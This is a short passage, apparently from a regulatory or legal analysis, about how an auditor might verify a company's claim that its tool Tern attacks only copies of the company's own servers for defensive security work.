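Suppose Larkfield replies that Tern attacks only copies of the company's own servers, that every flaw it finds goes to product security for repair, and that its lawyers approved the project under the order's allowance for defensive work. The auditor can check the first two claims against Tern's command logs and the repair records, and ask for the lawyers' advice, though Larkfield may refuse because such advice is usually confidential. If all three claims are true, the conclusion of the equivalence test hardly changes, but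 an unlawful breach may be much less likely. If the order's wording is unclear, the regulator might do better to clarify it than to seek a fine.
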